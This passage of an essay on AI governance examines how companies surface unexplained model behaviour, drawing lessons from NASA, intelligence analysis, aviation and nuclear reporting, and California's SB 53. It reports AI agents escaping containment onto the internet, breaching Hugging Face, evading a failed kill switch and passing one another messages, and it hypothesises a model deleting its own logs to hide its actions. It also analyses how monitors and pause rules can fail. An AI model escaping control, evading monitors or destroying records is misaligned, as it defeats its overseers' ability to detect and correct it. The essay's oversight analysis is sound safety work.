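This doubt disappeared at a different stage than the survey answers did. Colleagues with access to the private report could read a clear statement of it, but Anthropic left it out of the version for everyone else.

METR's own findings were also uncertain. METR explained in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to interpret much of it. The summary at the top of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported only that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice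 as quickly as a year before.

### Employees who think executives are out of touch

Risk reports show how companies summarize doubts that somebody has already collected. Doubts that staff raise in meetings, or decide not to raise, are much harder to trace. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) relied on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be released safely. Multiple employees of leading AI companies felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

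Mills does not name these people or say how many of them thought executives were out of touch. The two companies employ thousands, and those who talk to reporters are probably unhappier than most. Readers also cannot tell what the executives had heard. An engineer might call the chief executive out of touch because a warning never got past a team lead, or because the chief executive heard it in person and was not persuaded. Only the first would be evidence that admissions fail to travel upward.

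Some senior people share the concern. Mills quotes Anthropic's alignment lead, who wrote publicly in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had delayed training a recent model to improve security, and an OpenAI spokesperson cited new safety requirements that could slow its releases. These statements don't show whether executives know about particular unexplained results.

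Anonymity is still a reasonable precaution. The researchers OpenAI dismissed that autumn said their former colleagues were afraid to speak, so a reporter who insisted on names would hear mostly from people who risked nothing by speaking.

Records of internal warnings would be better evidence, and at least one politician has asked for them. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote to Anthropic in August about its models' break-ins. His follow-up letter listed questions the company had not fully answered, including whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it that such an incident could happen (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026).

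### A committee that asked for more data

The best evidence that people at the top do ask comes from OpenAI. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the board's Safety and Security Committee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. Many other times, it had asked for information or more data before its final review, which also delayed the model. Kolter said there had been no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns for stronger nonprofit control of OpenAI, quotes the testimony.

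Directors who send back a thin summary and ask for the details behind it can recover doubts that managers have dropped. The informal requests may matter more than the two formal delays, because a committee that asks for data "many" times presumably often finds the first version inadequate. Staff who expect such questions also have a reason to leave their doubts in. The testimony is particularly useful because Not For Private Gain calls it encouraging despite being critical of OpenAI.

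But Kolter was testifying about his own committee, in a case where OpenAI's governance was under attack. The public does not know which models the committee delayed, what it asked for or whether the answers changed anything. Kolter's testimony leaves unclear whether the committee was requesting missing test results, which is routine, or an explanation of a strange result, which would bear directly on opacity.

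The committee's members are also part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have dedicated staff to help them oversee the company. It is not known whether anyone had told them about the agents' earlier escapes before the Hugging Face breach.

### Three specific admissions

AI companies volunteer their ignorance more readily than companies in most industries, which counts against the idea that they systematically hide it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that developers do not understand how their own AI creations work and that outsiders are right to be concerned. The head of an aircraft manufacturer would be unlikely to write this about its planes, although Amodei's admission was a general one.

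System cards are better evidence because they describe particular models. In the same month, OpenAI reported in the card for o3 that the model had invented facts in 33% of its answers to a set of questions about people, about twice the rate of an earlier model, o1. OpenAI noted that o3 made more claims overall, both true and false, but wrote that more research was needed to understand the cause. This admission resembles the engineer's "we cannot say why". It changed no visible decision, since OpenAI published the card on the day it released the model, but customers could still use it when deciding whether to trust o3 with facts about people.

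An admission about Claude Opus 4 did change a decision in May 2025, when Anthropic said it was "no longer comfortable ruling out" that the model needed stronger protections against people seeking biological weapons. In a trial, participants who used the model scored 63% on plans for acquiring such a weapon, against 25% for those with only the internet. The ratio was about 2.5, below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8. The company applied the protections anyway, though they failed to cover contractors' traffic for the next 11 months. It has since required them for every model at least as capable.

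The third admission came with Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic wrote in the system card, quoted in LifeArchitect's *The Memo* (2026), that most of its automated tests "no longer provide useful evidence" for ruling out a dangerous level of autonomy in AI research. The company therefore turned to the survey of 16 staff, and it still released the model.

Anthropic's two admissions concerned what a model could do, and only OpenAI's concerned a behaviour whose cause was unknown. Anthropic probably gave Opus 4 its protections because it had agreed beforehand that being unable to rule out a danger was reason enough to act, and because it could add them without holding back the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers only the most severe risks, so under that policy OpenAI could release o3 to customers without first explaining why it invented facts.

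## Procedures that treat "cause unknown" as a finding

For decades, spacecraft engineers have decided in advance what should happen when they can't explain a failure, much as Anthropic did for dangers it couldn't rule out. The engineers' failure reports include a code for an unknown cause, which in some cases requires a senior manager's signature before launch. Intelligence agencies and AI companies have tried other ways to routinely record what they don't know.

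### Two ratings for every failure

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which builds robotic spacecraft, gives each failure found in testing two ratings. NASA's *Risk Rating of Problem/Failure Reports* describes the method, which JPL used on missions including Viking, Voyager and Galileo. The effect rating, from 1 to 3, measures how badly the failure would have hurt the mission in flight. The cause rating, from 1 to 4, combines how well engineers understand the failure with how much they trust the repair.

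| Cause rating | Cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known | Certain |
| 2 | Unknown | Certain |
| 3 | Known | Uncertain |
| 4 | Unknown | Uncertain |

A report becomes a "red flag" if its effect rating is 2 or 3 and its cause rating is 3 or 4. Engineers must then attach a statement explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable, and the project manager has to sign it. The red flag comes up for discussion again at later reviews, including the last one before launch. Fewer than 5% of reports become red flags, so a manager can read them all.

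Engineers must ignore backups when they rate the effect of a failure. Under that rule, nobody could have used the second ring to justify a mild rating for the shuttle's O-ring joint.

However, the flag depends on whether engineers trust the repair, so a serious failure that nobody can explain gets a 2 and no flag if they do. This is sometimes reasonable, since a team that replaces a whole circuit board may not need to know which part of it failed. JPL also has a partial safeguard. According to NASA's *Problem/Failure Report Independent Review/Approval*, a project's systems engineers review every report with an unknown cause, so the admission reaches someone outside the original team even if the project manager never sees it.

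Under the detailed criteria, an engineer who understands a problem less can give it a milder rating. An engineer who knows the cause but treats only the symptom must give a 3, which can raise a flag, while one who doesn't know the cause but has stopped the symptom from appearing may give a 2.

### Rating the missing log files

Suppose the company in the log-file case adopted JPL's scales. Its staff rely on the logs to find out what a model did, so losing them has a significant effect and rates a 2. The team lead points out that another server keeps copies, but backups don't change the rating.

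The engineer can't explain the deletions, but she takes away the model's permission to delete files, runs the test another 200 times and sees no deletions. If she calls the repair certain, the cause rating is 2 and the head of the release never has to look at it. If she calls it uncertain, the rating is 4 and the head of the release must sign before Thursday.

The new test is fairly good evidence that the repair did something. If the model were still deleting its logs in 1.5% of runs, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing 200 clean runs. But if the repair had cut the rate to 0.5%, the chance would be 37%. The test is also weak evidence about other ways the model could lose a log, such as overwriting it with blank lines. If training has somehow taught the model to avoid leaving records, it may well find one of these ways, just as OpenAI's agents found a new way onto the internet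 within two days of the July repair.

The rating should therefore be 4. An AI company that copied JPL's scales should probably drop the rating of 2 for any behaviour a model has learned. Every unexplained behaviour with a serious effect would then go to a senior manager, however good the repair looked.

### Ways around the ratings

NASA's *Pre-Flight Problem/Failure Reporting Procedures* (1996) describes a similar system used at the Goddard Space Flight Center. Anyone who knew of a problem could file a report. A review board that included the engineer responsible for the failed item and the project manager or a deputy then chose the ratings. The project manager had to sign every red flag in person. A manager could therefore help decide whether a failure got the rating that required their own signature.

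The form also made it easier to enter a guess than to admit that the cause was unknown. It had a box for the cause, with an instruction to define "the actual direct cause", but the code for an unknown cause was further down, in a part reserved for the board. Goddard's documents also defined a cause rating of 2 inconsistently. It meant that the failure might recur in the procedure, but "no possibility of recurrence" in the instructions for the form.

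Staff can also avoid a flag by lowering the effect rating. JPL gives the lowest effect rating to faults in test equipment and mistakes by its operators, which makes sense because neither flies on the spacecraft. But this gives a team a reason to blame the equipment. In the log-file case, staff could blame the deletions on a quirk of the test computers and rate them a 1. JPL limits this by requiring the hardware or software to then pass the test it failed. That works for a fault that appears every time, but a model that deletes its logs in 1.5% of runs would pass a single repeat 98.5% of the time.

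### When nobody can find the cause

Under NASA Goddard's *Guideline for Forming and Operating Failure Review Boards and Anomaly Review Boards* (2019), which the center extended in September 2025, an unknown cause is now enough by itself to make a failure report a red flag. A report is also a red flag if nobody can reproduce the failure, or if the failure left no evidence beyond the first sighting.

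Goddard expects staff to stop work as soon as something unexpected happens and record the state of everything involved. They may not even unplug a cable, because troubleshooting too early can destroy the evidence and leave a failure that nobody can verify. At an AI company, the equivalent would be to save the exact version of the model, its instructions and the state of its computer before anyone reruns the test. These records would also help with the difficulty check that Backus and Little propose, since a reviewer needs them to judge whether a question had an answer.

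When a serious failure occurs at NASA Goddard, managers convene a board of specialists. Goddard warns the board that its early theories will often be wrong and tells it to look for evidence against its favorite one. If the board still can't find the cause, it should write down what it tried, which explanations remain possible and whether it is submitting a risk for the project to consider. It should also "clearly state that the charter cannot be satisfied", meaning that it can't fulfill its instruction to find the cause. The chair can publish the report without everyone's agreement and attach dissenting views.

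This is close to a template for admitting specifically what is not understood. A board can follow it and complete its work without finding an answer, whereas an engineer using the 1996 form had an empty box to fill.

The handbook is only guidance, and managers decide whether a failure deserves a board. Before that, somebody must decide that a routine problem record is serious enough to become a failure report. A problem that stays a routine record never gets a flag. A flag doesn't stop a launch, because the project can accept the risk, much as NASA accepted Starliner's thruster failures as an "unexplained anomaly". But the flag does leave a record that a named person accepted the risk knowing that the cause was unknown.

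### How likely, and how sure

A policymaker who hears from intelligence analysts that something is "likely" can't tell whether that judgment rests on ten good sources or one bad one. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies told policymakers that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that the agencies had not adequately explained the uncertainties behind their judgments. For example, the claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories relied heavily on one defector, code-named Curveball, whom American analysts could not question.

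Congress then required the agencies to express uncertainty properly, and in 2007 the Director of National Intelligence issued Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). Under the current version, from 2015, analysts must separate the likelihood of an event from their confidence in the basis for that judgment. They express likelihood on a seven-step verbal scale, where "unlikely" means 20–45%, for example, and "very likely" means 80–95%. They may not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, and they must explain what causes their uncertainty, such as a gap in the evidence.

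In this style, the engineer could write, "It is very unlikely (5–20%) that customers will lose logs in more than 1 run in 20. We have low confidence in this estimate because we don't know what triggers the deletions." An executive who read only the first sentence would probably approve the release, but one who also read the second might ask a question.

Separate scales would not have been enough in 2002. The estimate on Iraq already listed confidence levels, and it put Iraq's possession of chemical and biological weapons under "high confidence". The analysts had misjudged the quality of their evidence, so their confidence rating repeated the mistake. The duty to explain the basis for a judgment might have helped more, because a reader who learned how much depended on Curveball could have asked who had met him.

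A low confidence rating also does not by itself require anyone to sign for it or delay a decision, and an analyst who wants to avoid scrutiny can choose "moderate" instead. Reviewers check a sample of finished reports against the standard, usually after policymakers have read them.

Readers often misunderstand the likelihood terms. Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested them on 924 people in *Verbal probabilities* (2019). Without guidance, participants' interpretations matched the official ranges only 32% of the time. Printing the range in brackets after the phrase raised this to 66%, while putting it in a linked table or a pop-up helped little. The participants were members of the public, and officials who read such reports every day may do better. Printing the numbers is the simplest improvement, though about a third of interpretations were still wrong when the numbers were in the sentence.

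Confidence is harder to define. Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018), split it into the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how far new information might change the estimate. In their experiments, each separately affected how national security professionals judged a high-stakes decision. The last seems the most useful for an unexplained fault. If another week of testing might show that customers would lose logs in 30% of runs, or in none, waiting could change the decision. If the engineer has no experiment left to try, waiting a week would help very little.

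### A rule that stops the work

Ratings and confidence levels still allow people to continue an activity. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI adopted a default rule that when its automated monitors issue their most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

This reverses the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers could not meet the night before the Challenger launch. Suppose a needless pause costs $50,000 and an escape that nobody stops costs $5 million on average. Pausing is cheaper whenever the chance that the alarm is real exceeds about 1%. That chance was about 6% in the invented figures used earlier for the June 27 alert. Staff who needed a reason to stop would probably let the test run at 6%, but they would have to pause it if they instead had to show that the alarm was false.

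The rule may be too slow for the last stage of an attack. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the activity coming to light, so an hour could pass before a pause. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that then halts a model's output within 35 seconds. On July 11, an agent uploaded a booby-trapped file to Hugging Face, and Hugging Face's computers disclosed confidential data in response three minutes later. But OpenAI's agents had already been reaching the internet for three days, so an hour would have been fast enough if the first signs had triggered an alert.

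False alarms are the main cost. If the monitors paged staff 40 times a month, 39 of those pages were false, and staff cleared two thirds of the false ones in time, the other 13 would cause needless pauses. At $50,000 each, those pauses would cost $650,000 a month, so the rule would be worth it only if it prevented a $5 million escape at least once every seven or eight months. Monitoring costs money too. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one new system that checks every token (a word or piece of a word) adds about 20% to the computing a model needs. OpenAI now requires it for its most capable training runs.

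People also stop believing alarms that are usually false. An engineer woken by 39 false alarms will expect the 40th to be false too. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the drug safety alerts on their computers. Many of those alerts may have been unimportant, but a doctor who dismisses nearly all of them can easily dismiss one that matters.

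The company also needs to define a "false" alarm. Staff under a 30-minute limit might have dismissed the June 27 alert as false once they traced it to a hacking test, without knowing why agents were leaving one another messages. A time limit could even encourage staff to settle for this kind of explanation, because finding one keeps the experiment running. The company could prevent this by requiring staff to explain the behaviour itself before they clear an alarm.

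People can routinely ignore a default rule, as airline crews do. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing and circle round if the aircraft isn't stable by a set height, for example because it is flying too fast. The Flight Safety Foundation reported in 2017 that crews did so in only about 3% of unstable approaches. Most of the other approaches ended without trouble, which presumably taught crews that they could ignore the rule.

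A company can avoid this problem by making the stop automatic. OpenAI is building software that will end a test if the people it pages don't respond. But automation can also fail. On September 20, an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in internet address filtering, and the kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026).

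The log files would not have triggered this rule, which covers only the most severe alerts. Handling three odd test runs requires a procedure that works over weeks.

### Safety cases with stated gaps

That procedure could be a safety case, a structured argument like the one BAE Systems wrote for the Nimrod. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that safety cases come from industries such as aerospace and nuclear power and now feature in the policies of leading AI developers. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes a safety case, which is about one system, from a document like OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which is about how a whole company manages risk. A gap in a safety case is therefore an admission about a specific system, provided somebody reads it before deciding.

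The writers start with a broad claim, break it into smaller ones and attach evidence to each. Safety engineers call a reason to doubt one of these steps a "defeater". In the log-file case, the company might claim that its staff would notice if the model did something harmful, and offer the logs as evidence. "The model sometimes deletes its logs, cause unknown" is a defeater for that claim. The writers record it beside the claim it weakens, whereas in a table of known problems it could pass for a minor logging issue.

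Eliminative argumentation, a method John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, builds the whole argument around doubts. The writers list the doubts about each claim and report how many they have eliminated. If they have eliminated four out of five, the reader can see the one that remains. The count can mislead, though, because that one may matter more than the other four together.

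Researchers have had less success turning these arguments into a single measure of confidence. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Stephen Barrett and colleagues worked through an argument that a model couldn't help much with cyberattacks. They found it hard to assign probabilities, but thought that trying to could improve the argument. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed methods for calculating confidence. Supporters of these methods had mostly offered examples with reasonable-looking answers, and Graydon and Holloway showed that the methods could also give implausible ones.

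The total matters because small doubts can add up. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic described writing a safety case about misalignment. The team identified nine ways a model might cause serious harm and wrote a couple of pages on why each was unlikely. Suppose the team had been 95% sure of each argument. If errors in the arguments were independent, the chance that all nine were right would be only 63%. If the arguments all depended on the same tests, and so were right or wrong together, it would be 95%.

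Neither figure allows for a tenth danger that nobody thought of. Anthropic's February risk report left out the platforms where contractors worked without the usual filters because its writers had not considered them.

OpenAI had already taken a step toward listing them. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, it commits to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable and foreseeable conditions under which that justification "may no longer hold". In September 2026 it published guidelines for full safety cases during training. It called these "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges as models become more capable.

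*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news summary, describes how OpenAI's training safety guidelines are supposed to work. Someone other than the safety case's writer looks for flaws in its argument, assesses the risk separately, and writes a dissent report. The training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If somebody later finds a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company must start its plan for pausing all affected training. In November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

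The veto is a change from the *Preparedness Framework*, which lets the chief executive overrule the advisory group. An engineer with an unexplained result should find it easier to persuade one senior reviewer than a committee.

### Whether safety cases become paperwork

Critics of safety cases worry that companies will write them to obtain approval and then file them away. Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that the Nimrod safety case had become essentially a paperwork exercise. In 2011 Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, warned that people whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence of that and tend to overlook evidence against it. If she is right, a longer and more careful case could make the people who write it more confident without making the system any safer.

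Supporters reply that the alternative is often an argument that nobody has written down. *Safety cases for frontier AI* describes writing the argument down as a useful stress test, because a team that has to state every step may find one it can't defend. Bowman's experience gives this some support. His group had already prepared detailed cases for hypothetical future models, but found that working on real ones revealed many important constraints.

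OpenAI's dissent report directly answers Leveson by giving someone the job of looking for danger. It will work only if that person has enough time, has access to the evidence and can criticize a colleague's project without being punished for it later. Jasmine Wang, who co-led OpenAI's safety cases program, was one of the three researchers the company dismissed in the autumn, according to the letter by Korbak and colleagues. The letter doesn't link her dismissal to that work, but the next person to write a dissent report will probably remember it.

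### What has been measured

| Procedure | What anyone has measured | What rests on reasoning or experience |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's failure ratings | Fewer than 5% of JPL's reports become red flags | That red flags prevent failures in flight |
| ICD 203 | Numbers in the text help readers interpret likelihood terms | That separate confidence ratings lead to better decisions |
| Default rules | Pilots rarely follow theirs, and doctors override most alerts in many settings | That OpenAI's rule will stop real escapes at a bearable cost |
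| Safety cases | Very little beyond case studies | That listing gaps makes companies more careful |

NASA calls its rating system "time-proven", but its engineers didn't compare missions that used the ratings with similar missions that didn't. Engineers who have used such a system for decades have presumably still learned something about its value. The experiments on likelihood terms are more rigorous, but they test whether readers understand a sentence, not whether they make good decisions after reading it.

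An AI company could collect better evidence from its own files. It could take 30 closed failure reports that name a cause and ask another team to reproduce each failure on demand from that cause. If the team couldn't do so in ten cases, up to a third of the company's "known" causes might be guesses. The company could also count the closed reports marked "cause unknown". A count of zero would be hard to believe from engineers who work on neural networks.

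## Protected channels and outside assessors

An unexplained result gets into a failure report or a safety case only if the engineer's managers allow it. Some industries therefore give employees a way around their managers, such as a confidential report to another organization, a formal right to object, or a conversation with an on-site inspector. AI companies and the governments that regulate them have begun to copy these arrangements.

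### Reporting without punishment

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descending toward Washington hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The pilots had taken an ambiguous clearance from air traffic control to mean they could descend. A United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same ridge six weeks earlier after a similar misunderstanding. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. According to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by a director of Denmark's aviation regulator, the crash led to the first American system for collecting reports of such incidents.

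The Aviation Safety Reporting System has operated since 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration funds it but NASA runs it, so pilots don't send their reports to the agency that could suspend their licences. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report any situation in which they believe safety was compromised, even if they don't know what caused it.

People who report also get some protection in return. A rule quoted in NASA (2016) bars the FAA from using a report to punish anyone unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of an accidental violation in some other way, it waives the penalty for people who reported the violation within ten days and had no others in the previous five years (NASA, 2021). NBAA (2012), a business aviation association, quotes the reporting system's director as saying that the system had never broken a reporter's confidentiality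 in 36 years and a million reports.

Denmark's aviation regulator could no longer keep incident reports confidential after 1997, when the country's freedom of information law forced it to reveal their contents. By 1998, Christensen writes, the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level. Parliament unanimously changed the law in 2001. Aviation staff now had to report incidents and could be fined for failing to, but they were safe from prosecution if they reported within 72 hours. The exceptions included accidents and sabotage, according to GAIN Working Group E, an international aviation safety group. It also became an offence to reveal who had filed a report.

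EUROCONTROL's *ATM Incident Reporting Culture* (2005) reproduces an account by Naviair, which employs Denmark's air traffic controllers. Naviair received 980 reports in the first year of the new reporting system, up from 15 the year before. But Naviair warns against comparing these figures, because the law also made controllers report many events they could previously ignore.

A fairer comparison uses only cases in which two aircraft came too close together, since controllers already had to report those. These reports rose from 15 to between 40 and 50, according to GAIN Working Group E. Controllers were probably reporting a larger share of these encounters, since the number of encounters is unlikely to have tripled in a year. Immunity is the most likely reason, though the threat of a fine and Naviair's extensive briefings may also have helped. Reports about flight operations, most of which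 come from pilots, rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003).

The Danish rules also suit people who don't understand what they saw. They cover any "irregular circumstance that has or may have influenced flight safety". Under a similar rule, an engineer could report three missing log files without naming a cause or proving that their absence was dangerous.

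Many puzzling reports together can also reveal a cause that no single reporter could see. Danish analysts who studied reports of aircraft straying onto runways found that the problem mainly concerned leisure pilots at one airport, which had a complicated layout and many training flights. The regulator had begun a campaign against the problem in late 2002. Reports of private aircraft straying onto runways rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 9 by 2006. Pilots may have stopped reporting them, but reports of all kinds held steady, with 3,617 in 2002 and an average of about 3,700 a year through early 2007.

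Immunity would do less for an AI engineer than for a pilot. An engineer who cannot explain the missing logs hasn't broken any rule, so there is no penalty to waive. She is more likely to worry about looking incompetent, or to think that nothing will come of her report. Naviair's other practices may be more useful to her. Its investigators reply when a report arrives and again after analyzing it. Many of them still work as controllers, which helps their colleagues take them seriously. Still, Naviair admits that controllers sometimes feel blamed when they read an investigation's conclusions.

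### Formal dissent at the nuclear regulator

An aviation report helps prevent the next incident without requiring anyone to reconsider a decision. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has two processes that do require this. An employee can refuse to agree to a document still under review, which the agency calls non-concurrence. Once the agency has settled its position, an employee or contractor can challenge it by filing a differing professional opinion. In the log-file case, the engineer would use non-concurrence before Thursday's release and file a differing professional opinion after it.

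Under NRC (2023), the agency then forms a panel of employees who know the subject, and the dissenter has a say in choosing them. The panel reports to a senior manager, who must give the dissenter a decision and the reasons for it. The dissenter can then appeal to the agency's top official or to the commissioners. The NRC aims to decide within 135 business days and to settle an appeal within another 77, or about ten months in total. Managers may act sooner if the issue seems urgent, but the plant would normally keep running in the meantime.

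Michael Peck, a former lead on-site inspector for the NRC at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used the process in 2013. Geologists had found another earthquake fault nearby, and Peck argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that important equipment would survive an earthquake on that fault. The NRC rejected his argument the following year, and the plant stayed open. As with the O-rings, much depended on whether someone had to prove the system safe or unsafe.

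Few people file these opinions. NRC (2014) counted 28 since 2004 in an agency with several thousand employees, and 24 of the 28 had led to a decision. It considered the process sound and believed most staff would be willing to use it. But a low count could mean that managers settle most disagreements informally, as the agency intends, or that staff are afraid to file.

Some evidence suggests that employees fear using these channels. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) reports that 75% of respondents to an NRC survey of employees who had used non-concurrence said they had received poor performance reviews afterwards. The agency later studied reprisals but withheld the whole study as part of its internal deliberations, according to NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018). The study leaked, and Utility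 Dive reported that everyone who answered a 2016 survey of dissenters felt that colleagues had excluded them from work and passed them over for promotion.

These percentages are less reliable than they look. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, the surveys were voluntary and staff filed fewer than a dozen differing professional opinions a year. If ten people had dissented and only the four who suffered for it replied, the survey would show that 100% had suffered when the true figure was 40%. Nobody compared the dissenters' careers with those of similar colleagues who had stayed quiet.

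However, the NRC Office of the Inspector General noted that reviews in 1987, 1989 and 1994 had all found that staff feared reprisals. When former commissioners, senior managers and staff met in June 2025 to discuss the agency's culture, improving both processes was still on the agenda, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025).

The difference from aviation is probably due in large part to whom the employee tells. A pilot reports an event to a separate organization, whereas an NRC dissenter tells the agency's own managers, usually under the dissenter's own name, that they have made a mistake or are about to. An engineer who admits to not understanding a model before its release doesn't have to accuse anyone, but once the head of the release has approved the model anyway, repeating the admission becomes dissent.

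### California's channel to the board

California's *SB 53*, which became law in September 2025, requires large AI developers to set up a process through which certain employees can anonymously report a danger or a violation of the act. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that every quarter the company must also give its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses, a summary of the reports and its responses.

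The quarterly summary gives concerns a shorter legal route to the board. Someone with a concern no longer has to persuade a team lead, the safety staff and an advisory group before a director can hear about it. But somebody in the company still writes the summary, and it may reach the directors up to three months after a release.

The channel applies only to companies that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026 OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both tests, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, though others may have met them since. Only employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents can report a danger that breaks no law. That group could be a handful of safety staff or anyone who works on security, and LawAI thinks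 a court may have to decide. Contractors and outside evaluators have no protection.

Anonymity is also harder to preserve in a research team than in aviation. Denmark had more than 6,000 licence holders when it introduced its system. If only four people know about the missing log files, their manager can probably guess who reported them.

### Whether "we don't understand this" qualifies

During debate on the bill, the California Senate Judiciary Committee cited "how complex and opaque these models can be" as a reason to protect staff who issue warnings. But the act protects people only when they report a danger or a violation, so it doesn't cover someone who reports only that a model is opaque.

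The bar for a danger is high. The danger must be "specific and substantial" and result from a catastrophic risk, meaning that a model could help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the listed kinds, such as a model evading its developer's control. An engineer who doesn't know why a model deletes its logs would struggle to estimate how many people it might kill.

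The act also requires companies to report certain incidents to the state, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. The deletion of the logs might be such an incident if the model did it to hide something and this showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but not if a clean-up script did it. The engineer doesn't know the cause, so she can't tell whether she has anything to report.

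The engineer has a better chance if her employer has overstated its safety measures. A developer may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, and any employee may report a violation. Suppose the company has assured the public that its complete logs would expose a dangerous model. The missing files then contradict that statement, and she can report the contradiction without explaining why the files are missing.

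| What the employee reports to the authorities | Likely protected by SB 53? |
|---|---|
| The model deletes its logs and nobody knows why | No, because the report identifies neither a danger nor a violation |
| The model deletes its logs, and there is evidence that it is hiding preparations for a major cyberattack | Yes, if the employee works on such risks |
| The company says its logs would expose a dangerous model, but some logs are missing | Yes, for any employee with reasonable cause to think the statement misleading |

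The act exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. An executive who has never heard that logs are missing can therefore vouch for the logs without breaking the law, much like the tram company's directors in *Derry v Peek*. Repeating the statement becomes much riskier once the engineer has told the executive about the gap, so an internal report has some legal force even when it would not count as whistleblowing.

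The act could also leave a puzzled engineer unprotected, because it sets a lower standard for reporting a danger than for suing over retaliation. An employee needs only a good-faith belief that there is a danger to use the anonymous channel, but must have had "reasonable cause" to believe it to sue. LawAI points out that someone could use the channel properly, lose their anonymity, face retaliation and have no claim under the act. Employees with a strange result and no explanation for it are the most exposed. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating, which is trivial for a business of this size, though an employee who wins a lawsuit can also get damages.

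A report that qualifies for protection still has to be assessed by someone with the expertise to judge it. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* notes that if someone reports that a model has evaded control, California's officials will have to understand the claim and test whether it is true. The state attorney general's office has said it is hiring an AI expert.

The European Union's whistleblower directive protects more people, including contractors and relatives of the person who reports. It covers reasonable suspicions of a breach of EU law, and the EU's AI Act extends it to breaches of the act. The AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so an employee might argue that a company broke the law by releasing a model without investigating a worrying behaviour. Showing that nobody investigated a behaviour is easier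 than showing that it is dangerous, so European law may protect an admission of ignorance somewhat better.

### What companies promise their staff

In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee quoted in its analysis of an earlier state bill. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were of little use to them because those laws concern illegal acts, and many of the risks they worried about were legal. They asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organization.

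Some company policies have since given staff a way to report broken rules, but not unexplained results. Anthropic's 2024 safety policy let staff anonymously report possible breaches of that policy, and OpenAI had a channel for reporting violations of its *Preparedness Framework*.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria, most of them from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The median for governance, which includes whether a company encourages staff to speak up, was 20%. A company that copied the best governance practice of each competitor would have scored 75%, so methods for scoring higher were already known. Most companies also scored near zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody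 had yet identified, a category that would often include unexplained behaviour.

These scores measure what companies have written down, so a company with frank staff would score badly if its policy were vague, and an excellent policy would score well even if everybody ignored it. Stelling and colleagues also scored the policies before most of the events of 2026.

### Evaluators inside the building

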